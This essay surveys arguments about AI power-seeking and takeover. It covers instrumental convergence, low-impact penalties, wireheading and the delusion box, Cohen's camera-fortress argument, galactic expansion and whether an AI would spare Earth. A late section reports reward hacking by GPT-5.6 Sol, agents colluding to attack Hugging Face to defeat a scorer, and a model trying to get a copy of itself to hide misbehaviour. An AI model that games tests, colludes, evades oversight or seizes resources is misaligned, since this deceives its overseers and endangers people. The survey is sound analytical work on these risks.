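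This argument is weaker than it seems, because consistent preferences need not be about resources or the distant future. An AI that always preferred giving an honest answer to a dishonest one, and cared about nothing else, would be perfectly consistent. Nobody could lead it through a circle of trades that left it worse off, and it would have little use for industrial resources. The argument also works only if the AI already minds losing resources enough to redesign itself.

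A better reply to Grace is that companies will want AIs that complete long tasks with little supervision, and such AIs have to overcome obstacles. She answers that economic incentives push in both directions, because customers want persistence but also want an assistant that stops when told to and respects limits they forgot to mention, such as not robbing a bank to finish a report. Nobody has shown where on the spectrum these pressures would leave a superintelligence. The paperclip AI is therefore best understood as an extreme case, and the less a system resembles it, the less reason there is to expect the same result.

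### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Even a perfectly rational agent might not behave as Bostrom expects. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes between whether resources would be useful to an AI and whether it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his own goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he would probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the convergence idea as the view that many kinds of agent will find power useful "and hence will pursue" it. Gallow denies that pursuing power follows from finding it useful.

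His example is an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would never face this trade-off, because delay doesn't affect its score.

To test the thesis more generally, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about an AI's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the AI is then as likely to prefer one as the other, because every set of desires that favours taking the steel mill has an opposite set that favours leaving it. In choices of several steps, he finds that the AI leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources,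 and concludes that convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

The result for one-off choices does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because people acquire resources to use them later, and a one-off choice has no later steps. Gallow's finding that an AI tends to keep choices open is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, although he warns that having more choices doesn't necessarily mean having more power in the ordinary sense.

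Gallow's way of drawing desires at random matters more. In his calculation, we can't infer anything about how much an AI likes one possible world from how much it likes another. Almost no goal that people would give a machine is like this. An AI that wants paperclips gives similar scores to all worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, whatever else is in them, and having more steel raises that number in nearly all of those worlds. We can expect the AI to want steel because we know something about its goal. Gallow could fairly reply that the thesis was supposed to hold even when we know nothing about the goal.

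*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a conclusion between these positions. It considers an agent with unknown goals choosing between two sets of future options, and finds some truth in the claim that the agent would be likely to choose the set that gives it more power. But the claim may not predict much, because we often can't tell which set that is without knowing the agent's goals. A fleet of ships, for example, is more useful than a library for some goals and less useful for others. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total power, because control over everything is useful for almost any goal. The argument is therefore stronger for a superintelligence with no rivals than for the agents companies now sell.

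*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom argues that resources promote an agent's goals, but he doesn't explain what it means to promote a goal. The paper considers two accounts, one based on raising the probability that a goal is achieved, and argues that neither supports his conclusions about the dangers of AI. This is less of a problem for a utility maximiser, since we can compare expected utilities directly.

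Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute only the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. If the paperclip AI changes its goal to making staples, it can do everything its paperclip goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. They argue that the AI has not been irrational about means, because it never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time.

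Bostrom had given the opposing argument years earlier. An agent judges its options by the goals it has when it chooses, so a paperclip maximiser would see becoming a staple maker as a terrible plan. A commenter on the LessWrong page *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* thinks the dispute is largely about the word "goal". The commenter says the AIs to fear are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill, even though he would not have objected to the change after taking it.

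The commenter's reply is enough for the maximisers in the formal models, because a plan that includes changing the goal leads to fewer paperclips and so scores lower. Southan and his co-authors have a stronger case against applying the thesis to agents that consider only their next step, or whose goals are more like current projects than lasting concerns. Even if they are right about all agents, an AI that changed its goal from making paperclips to making staples would still need steel.

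### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Giving the AI a more limited goal may not prevent it from remaking the world. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. If it makes ten, counts them and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, its expected score is 0.999. Making a few spares and counting again could raise the score to 0.9999, and posting guards could raise it slightly more. A pure maximiser takes every such improvement, however small, as long as doing so sacrifices nothing the AI cares about. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, therefore groups an AI that only wants to keep one button pressed with the paperclip maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's similar idea that a machine trying to prove a single theorem might use up the Earth to build computers.

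A small penalty for using material can change this completely. If the AI loses 0.001 points for each tonne it uses, guarding the paperclips with a tonne of equipment would lose it ten times as many points as the 0.0001 it could still gain from greater certainty. It therefore makes its ten paperclips and stops. A deadline has much the same effect in Gallow's milk example. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also mentions that a goal of using as few resources as possible would limit an AI's growth. The goal's wording still matters, because an AI that wanted the whole world to use few resources would have a reason to stop everyone else from using them.

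Another proposal goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that agents could "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer told to make ten paperclips with 99 per cent certainty doesn't need to conquer the world, but the rule allows it to, because conquest would also meet the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one sure way to satisfice is to build a powerful maximiser to do the work. An easily satisfied AI would often leave the world alone, but its designers would need to give it some reason to prefer the modest plan.

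### AIs built for low impact

Low-impact AI makes that preference explicit. Turner and other researchers have developed a method called attainable utility preservation, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action:

R(s,a) − (λ/N)·Σ|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no action)|

R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The designers also choose N auxiliary goals, which the AI is not supposed to pursue. Q_i(s,a) is how well the AI could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The penalty is the average change in these abilities, compared with doing nothing, multiplied by λ, which sets how cautious the AI is.

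Suppose a paperclip AI can either use its own stock of wire or buy a steel mill that is for sale today only. Its two auxiliary goals are to build cars and to prove theorems. If it does nothing, it could score 50 on each.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Cars | Theorems | Average change | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use its own wire | 10 | 49 | 50 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Buy the mill | 40 | 90 | 80 | 35 | 5 |

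Without the penalty, the AI buys the mill. With λ at 1, it uses its own wire instead. If λ is below about 0.87, the penalty is too weak to stop it from buying the mill. If λ is above 20, the penalty for using even its own wire outweighs the gain, so the AI does nothing.

The method relies on resources being useful for many purposes. A mill makes the AI better at building cars, and also at proving theorems, because the mill's income can buy computers. Designers can therefore detect a gain in power without listing every way to misuse a mill. The method assumes only that resources are useful to have, which Gallow finds plausible for some of the aims on Bostrom's list. Turner and his colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, including one based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. We can learn little from those tests about a superintelligence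 that could look for gaps in the formula.

If the mill is for sale every day, an AI that does nothing today could still buy it tomorrow. Its ability to build cars is then almost the same whether it buys or waits, so the penalty is close to zero and doesn't stop the AI from buying the mill.

Whether a low-impact AI could change anything important depends on what counts as impact. This penalty applies to changes in what the AI itself could achieve, rather than changes in the world. Suppose the AI prints a design for a cheap new source of energy. Its own abilities hardly change, since it could have printed the design the next day. The penalty is therefore small, but people who build the design might transform the economy. The AI could then meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI while controlling no resources beyond its own computer, though the change would happen only as fast as firms,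 regulators and construction crews could work.

A penalty on all changes to the world would rule out the energy design as well as the steel mill. The AI would be safe largely because it did so little of use, and its owners would be tempted to weaken the penalty by lowering λ. Like other motivational defeaters, this restraint fails if a rival laboratory builds a maximiser, unless the cautious AI's designers made preventing that one of the few large effects they allowed.

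### The paperclip world and the criteria

If the paperclip AI succeeded, its effects would meet every criterion for a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They would be broad, and they would be practically irreversible because the AI would have removed or overpowered everyone who might want to undo them. They would also be extreme, since the AI would probably kill everybody, and Muehlhauser's threshold is 15 per cent of humanity. The world would be unrecognisable with no people left in it.

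Almost everyone would call this a catastrophe. It would look little better from Chalmers's neutral standpoint, even to someone who values lives for their intelligence and complexity. The AI might be more intelligent than all of humanity, but it would build other minds only if they helped to make paperclips, and it would turn as much matter as possible into objects with no mind.

An AI with the same goal but no more power than an ordinary company would have a very different effect. If it stole steel, the police would intervene, so it would usually make more paperclips by buying steel and selling some of its output. It would have the same reasons to want the whole Earth, but no better way to get it than running a factory.

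## The AI that turns to its own reward signal

A paperclip maximiser gains nothing from a false count of its paperclips, but an AI whose goal is a high count can reach it most quickly by changing the number directly. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro links the word "wireheading" to rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats refused food and sex and constantly pressed a pleasure button.

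A superintelligence that behaved like those rats looks like the best candidate for a very capable AI that would change the world little. It would set its reward to the maximum and seemingly need nothing more from the world. Whether it would leave the world alone depends on how much effort it takes to keep the reward high and how far into the future the AI cares about its reward.

### The delusion box

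In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but because such an agent never fails for lack of intelligence, any strange behaviour must come from its goal.

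The delusion box is a program between the agent and the world that can change what the agent observes. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it at every step, for example to report the maximum reward whatever happens. The cloth over the cleaning robot's camera is a crude version of this, since it can show the robot only one picture.

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents:

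- The reinforcement-learning agent wants as much reward as possible. Its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with its other observations.
- The goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached a goal, and the sooner the better.
- The prediction-seeking agent gains a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date.

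Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries the box, it can expect a reward of at least p. If it ignores the box, it can expect at most p·r + (1 − p), because the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world with no box. Trying the box is therefore certainly better once:

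p > 1/(2 − r)

A cleaning robot that expects an average reward of 0.6 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the figure is 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be that sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs even less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose the goal takes 20 steps of real work, but a sequence of five observations would make it look achieved. The agent will use the box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 32,768 chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent can set the box to show only zeros and never make another wrong prediction.

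The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for an endless row of zeros, because it can learn nothing from observations it chose itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for AGI. It would be more interested in the world, but that doesn't make it safe. Its goal concerns its own knowledge, and so in a sense the agent itself, but it can reach that goal only by investigating everything else. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence implies that it would want many telescopes, laboratories and computers.

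The arguments are less rigorous than their notation suggests. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and Hibbard also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that they are not complete proofs. The main idea is simple enough to hold without complete proofs. If an agent's utility depends only on what it observes, and it can choose what it observes, it has no reason to get the observation by doing the intended task.

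### Judging plans by present standards

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the plan it expects to bring the highest reward. An agent can instead choose the plan whose outcome rates best by its present utility function. Omohundro claims that this second kind would refuse to wirehead, as long as its utility function describes what its makers want to happen in the world. According to the abstract of Omohundro's paper on AI drives, almost all such systems would also protect their utility measurements from corruption. A robot whose utility depended on a clean floor would therefore remove a cloth that someone else put over its camera, because the cloth would make it miss dirt.

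*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a design rule called current-RF optimisation, in which an agent uses its current reward function (RF) to evaluate its future behaviour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of the problem this rule addresses. A manufacturer sends an agent wireless updates, and the agent discovers that it can write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. An ordinary reward maximiser would install it. An agent that follows the rule would not, because it would stop working after the update, and its current reward function would score that badly.

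The rule protects the reward function but not the information it uses. If the function calculates reward from the camera's picture, the cleaning robot still has a reason to cover its camera, though none to rewrite its program.

| What the cleaning robot tries to make high | Reason to rewrite its scoring program | Reason to cover its camera |
|---|---|---|
| The number it will receive | Yes | Yes |
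| The score its present program would give to future pictures | No | Yes |
| The cleanliness of the floor, according to its model of the room | No | No |

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes Hibbard's preferred approach, basing utility on a model of the world, as the natural way to avoid wireheading. The approach works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

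An agent that judges plans by its present utility function can still wirehead if that function is about the agent itself. One of Omohundro's examples is a system that wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible. By its present standards, the best plan is to overwrite that function with zero. Omohundro calls this case very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. But wanting a high reward signal is a less unusual goal of the same sort, and training on reward could produce it by accident.

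In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that even an AI with a goal about the outside world might contain a part that wireheads. He imagines an AI with five modules, one each to interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results by the AI's values, and pick a plan. If the module that picks plans became extremely good at anticipating the ratings, it could start choosing actions that would lead the rating module to give inflated scores in future, or rewire that module directly. It would then have a reason to guard the rating module so that the high ratings continued.

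A commenter on the page asks why anyone would train the deciding module to improve future ratings instead of making the best decision now. This is a good objection, because the module gains nothing from rewiring the ratings unless it looks ahead. Armstrong thinks careful design should avoid the problem. But his example shows that ruling out wireheading requires knowing what each powerful part of the system optimizes for, as well as the AI's official goal.

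### Whether a wireheaded AI would do nothing

In a simple enough world, wireheading leaves an agent with nothing further to pursue. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, includes a small grid with a special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can change its sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program allows, roughly 10^16. Every action then gives the same reward, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

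An AI that found such a shortcut early might never become dangerous. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests in a footnote that a reinforcement-learning agent may be unable to become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and therefore can't protect or improve its own hardware. But the footnote is about the agents of its time, so it gives little reassurance about a future system that knows it runs on a computer people can unplug.

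Ring and Orseau studied this difference in the second half of their paper. They put the agent's code inside the world, where other things could alter it. In their simplest case, the world can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to give no reward. The agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step while its own program is running, but the reward stops if the simpleton replaces it. Getting the most reward is then the same task as keeping the original code intact, so the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival.

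The reward-seeking agent can still watch for danger while deceiving itself, because it needs to fake only its reward and can leave its other observations untouched. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace what they see, so they can't watch for danger while doing so. Ring and Orseau think a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state and only then deceive itself. It might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, which the rest of the world would notice to very different degrees.

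An agent whose only goal is to survive could also become very passive. Ring and Orseau imagine a world that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking that action for good, even if the action later becomes harmless. It could settle into a few safe habits and never discover what else it could do. This happens because the world punishes exploration. Where exploring is safe, a survival agent has a reason to learn more, because understanding dangers helps it avoid them.

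### The camera and the fortress

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would be extremely dangerous. In an article on the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument using an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and an AI receives the number as its reward and tries to maximize it.

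The magic box removes the usual worry that the designers have measured the wrong thing. But the AI's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's picture, so either could be what determines its reward. The AI can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it learns that the reward depends on the camera's picture. From then on, it has no reason to improve the world except where that helps it control the picture.

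The argument rests on six assumptions, which are roughly these:

- The AI is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of how its surroundings work.
- It understands what it could gain from an experiment, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong built-in belief that its reward comes from the box and not from the camera.
- It can test the two explanations without risking much reward.
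- It is possible for an AI to gain enough power to take control of its reward and defend it.
- A sufficiently advanced AI would beat people in a contest for that power.

An AI that controls the picture and wants it to show a 1 forever must still protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. More energy could always reduce the risk of damage slightly, so Cohen and Hutter expect the AI to use all the energy it can get to build a "fortress" around the camera, leaving none for people to live on.

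In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely this is if AGI arrives by 2070. He gives humanity at most a 61 per cent chance of survival, and says he has biased each figure towards survival. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that governments or smaller groups stop people from deploying dangerous AI. He allows only 10 percentage points for the possibility that every dangerously advanced system built without regard to his argument violates at least one of its assumptions. These numbers are Cohen's judgements, but they show which parts of the argument he considers secure.

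### Whether trained systems want reward

The most common objection is that, like the cleaning robot, a system trained on reward may end up with some other goal. A chess program might earn more reward than any human could just by trying to win. Similarly, people learn partly through reward signals in the brain, but most don't devote their lives to raising those signals. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything else and still refuse it because they care about other things.

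Cohen grants the point about chess but argues that it doesn't extend to an agent that must master many unfamiliar tasks. Suppose researchers keep putting an AI into video games it has never seen, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, work out what raises the score, and do that. Cohen sees no difference between this and deliberately trying to get reward. He thinks an agent that had learned this strategy in games would consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. In his view, people are indifferent to their own reward signals because of inborn instincts, which an AI trained only on reward would lack.

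Cohen's reply shows that a versatile AI must be able to pursue reward when it doesn't know what else to aim for. The claim that it would keep doing so everywhere is less convincing. A person can use the score to work out what success means in a new video game without wanting to hack the machine afterward. Cohen's argument requires the AI to extend the strategy from unfamiliar tasks to everything it does, and whether it would may depend on details of training that neither side can yet specify.

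Current chatbots also have a safeguard that Cohen's simple agent lacks. Developers usually train them with a penalty for behaving too differently from an earlier model that only predicts text. Cohen's essay makes an exception for agents that developers keep very close to a policy that imitates people. However, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that the penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent when the model it must resemble only predicts what a trusted person would do.

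### How far ahead the AI looks

An AI that would cover a camera to get reward would still need a further reason to take the Earth's energy, such as protecting that reward. Suppose an AI has fixed its reward at 1 per year, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something destroys the arrangement. It can expect about 1,000 years of reward. A fortress that cut the yearly risk to 1 in a million would raise this to about a million years.

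An AI that counts every future year equally would choose to build the fortress even if that meant fighting humanity with only a 1 per cent chance of winning. A 1 per cent chance of a million years is worth 10,000 years on average, ten times the thousand years of perfect reward the AI could expect by staying quiet.

Suppose the AI values each year's reward 10 per cent less than the year before. A risk-free future is worth 10 units of reward to it, and its present arrangement is worth 9.91. If taking control of the world involved even a 2 per cent chance of destruction, the expected value would be at most 9.8, and the AI would do better to leave people alone. It might still take every precaution that carried no risk.

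An AI with a shorter planning horizon has less to gain from building a fortress. If it cared only about the next minute's reward, it would have no reason to start a fortress that took years to build. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a very "myopic" agent as one that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. An ordinary dog that has learned a trick may plan ahead by following its owner into the next room, where the treats are. A truly myopic dog would do the trick when asked but would never go looking for the owner. Cohen accepts that his argument does not apply to myopic agents.

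A short horizon is therefore one of the few features that could make a wireheaded superintelligence nearly harmless. It could cover its camera with a cloth every morning and do nothing else until its developers replaced it because they wanted a more useful system. The AI would still be dangerous if it could do a lot of damage within a minute. And people usually want AI for long projects, so they have a reason to give it a long horizon.

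A wireheaded superintelligence with a long horizon and enough power could make the world as unrecognisable as the paperclip maximiser would, even though its goal concerns only one number, its reward signal. It might have no interest in steel, cities or human beings for their own sake, and still treat them all as either materials for protecting that signal or threats to it.

### Models that cheat on their tests

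Some existing AI systems raise their scores without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking, though none has built a fortress to protect its reward. METR (2026) found an especially large amount of reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It gave the model software tasks and counted it as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

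METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts. Counting them as failures gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

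The 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates shows how easily a score can fail to reflect the ability it should measure. The gap is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a test score is not the same as the reward signal in training, and the model gained nothing lasting by passing. It may have learned in training that such shortcuts work and repeated them. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

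An incident in July 2026 had much larger effects outside the test. OpenAI was evaluating agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

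This is the best evidence so far against the idea that an AI concerned with its own score must be inert. The agents were trying to score well on a test, yet they attacked a company that had no part in setting the test. They also behaved somewhat like the AI with the camera, forming theories about what determined their score and running experiments to check them. They believed the scorer would verify that they had found the answer in the intended way, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as METR knows.

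Unlike Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, some of these agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, to get information that would help the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do this unless it expected something in return. METR's account is limited, though, because its investigators had too many long transcripts to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the agents' activity.

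We can't tell from either case whether a superintelligence would try to secure its reward forever. The agents were working on finite tasks, and many stopped when their runs were cut off. They never had to choose whether to prevent a shutdown, as an AI with a long horizon and the power to do so would.

METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour in tests, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

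## The AI that leaves Earth

An AI that wanted to power a fortress around its camera would find most of the available energy away from Earth. The AI might therefore go into space to collect that energy and leave people alone.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his early work on deep learning, expects AIs to leave Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted they would realise that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere". Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects AIs to set their own goals, begin expanding this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. The year before, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and AI throughout the galaxy a few million years later.

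In the faster of his two timetables, AIs travel as radio signals at the speed of light. They can be sent this way only to places that already have a receiver and a computer to run them, so slower machines would have to reach each one first.

Some writers conclude that humans and AIs would have little to fight over. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) points out that people need a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs could use the whole universe, and predicts that they will leave "and never look back". Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts that humans and AIs compete for land at present, but expects this to end when AIs find better energy in space, and thinks they may then leave most of the Earth to us. But being able to live in space doesn't give an AI a reason to give up Earth, just as settling cold countries didn't lead humans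 to abandon the warm ones.

Schmidhuber expects a large change. He compares the expansion to the origin of life and calls it much more than another industrial revolution. Trillions of factories would transform the solar system even if none of them affected Earth.

### Minds that go inwards

In *The transcension hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2012) proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient structures, and ends in something like a black hole. He argues that black holes may be ideal places to compute, collect energy and merge with other civilisations. He compares this process to biological development, in which chance affects many details but the main stages come in a fixed order. In his view, a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a rare developmental failure. If he is right, this could help explain the Fermi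 paradox, which asks why nobody has seen an alien civilisation when the universe seems to have room for many.

Smart's predictions suggest that an AI that shrank to a speck would not leave the rest of the world alone. He expects a civilisation's radio signals to stop, and later all visible evidence of its planet and atmosphere to disappear. He also predicts that astronomers will find a region of the galaxy where planets with signs of life are unusually rare. If the same happened here, Earth would not survive the AI's departure in any familiar form; if compressed into a black hole, it would be less than two centimetres across.

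An AI that needed only a mountain's worth of matter could leave the rest of the planet intact. But greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of matter an AI would use. For example, computer chips have shrunk for decades while the data centres that house them have grown.

Smart (2021) adds in *The Goodness of the Universe* that networks of minds become more ethical as they become more complex, but concedes that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) object in *Eternity in six hours* that, for the hypothesis to hold, any such tendency would have to affect every member of every civilisation, whatever their values.

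### What an expansion would take

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how hard it would be to send probes to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people would eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including intelligence and self-replication, and to automate any task.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. This is a Dyson swarm, a version of the Dyson sphere made of separate pieces. The mirrors beam power back to Mercury, where the machines use it to dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg make four main assumptions:

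- A third of the sunlight that the mirrors catch becomes useful power.
- A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet.
- Each load of material takes five years to become working collectors.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

Growth is exponential because each load provides power to lift a larger one. The machines take Mercury apart in just over 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four.

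The swarm then powers the launch. In the version with fusion rockets, each probe carries a self-replicating machine weighing 30 grams. The whole probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it the rocket that slows it down on arrival. Two probes go to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Launching them all takes the swarm's full energy output for six hours.

That figure depends heavily on the replicator's weight. If it weighed 500 tonnes, like a design from 1980, the same launch would take about 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. The Mercury timetable is less sensitive to small errors, because exponential growth soon makes up for a slow start. But it requires mines and factories that run and copy themselves without people, which nobody has built.

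Mercury orbits between Earth and the Sun, and half its material would be enough to surround the Sun with a layer of mirrors half a millimetre thick. Unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, Earth would go dark and freeze. People might notice little for the first two decades, since most of the mirrors would arrive near the end of construction.

An AI whose only aim was to launch the probes could uncover the Sun after six hours, but one with any further use for the energy would have a reason to keep the Sun covered.

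### Using Earth and space together

Nate Soares, who helped devise the Bit Universe model, applies the same reasoning to Earth in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an AI indifferent to people would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's if collecting it yielded more energy than it used.

The amount of energy is small, though. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked for years, that burning the living things on a square metre of ground gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. All life on Earth would then hold about as much energy as ten days of Earth's sunlight, which Armstrong and Sandberg's finished swarm could collect in about a thousandth of a second. The biosphere would be far more valuable to an AI that had only just begun to build, because Earth is the nearest stock of energy and materials.

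Soares also thinks the AI would worry about competition, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might be a real threat to the first. He expects the AI to find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them indefinitely while they tried to evade it. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman replies that even several superintelligent police officers for each human would use little energy compared with what keeps the human alive. This is convincing if the AI already has factories throughout the solar system, but an AI with a few data centres and many enemies might not be able to spare the officers.

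### The price of Earth's sunlight

The swarm doesn't have to block Earth's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates how much energy an AI would give up by letting that light through.

By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d. The area of that sphere is 4πd². Earth, with radius R, catches the light that falls on a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore:

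πR² / 4πd² = (R/d)² / 4

Earth's radius R is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres, so R/d is about 0.0000427 and Earth's share of sunlight, (R/d)²/4, is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77.

Yudkowsky argues that being able to afford a gift doesn't give a rich person a reason to make it. Arnault could give you $77 without noticing, but he probably won't. If he spent $77 on each of a series of randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

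Perhaps people could pay for the light. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hotdogs and buns cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But the example assumes that the weaker country keeps its land, and doesn't show that the stronger one would lose by seizing it. An AI would sell people their sunlight only if it valued what they made with the light more than what it could make with the same light itself. Yudkowsky mentions horses, which people sent to glue factories when cars could do their work.

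The $77 is also a minimum, because it covers only the light that hits Earth. The Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth, so keeping the whole Sun visible from Earth would require a very wide gap at Mercury's distance. About 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light would pass through the gap, and most of that would miss Earth. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $2.3 million. The AI could recover most of the lost light by placing more collectors farther out. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* suggests lighting Earth artificially instead, using less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

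### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, is more hopeful because an AI would give up so little by sparing humanity. In the comments on Soares's post, he guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting the environment or on gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects most minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

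This is a good reply to the comparison with Arnault. A stranger who wants $77 is one of billions, but only one civilisation would have created the AI. Yudkowsky's argument works for an AI with no concern for people, which he says is all he means it to show. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, partly because an AI with a slight preference about people might slightly dislike them.

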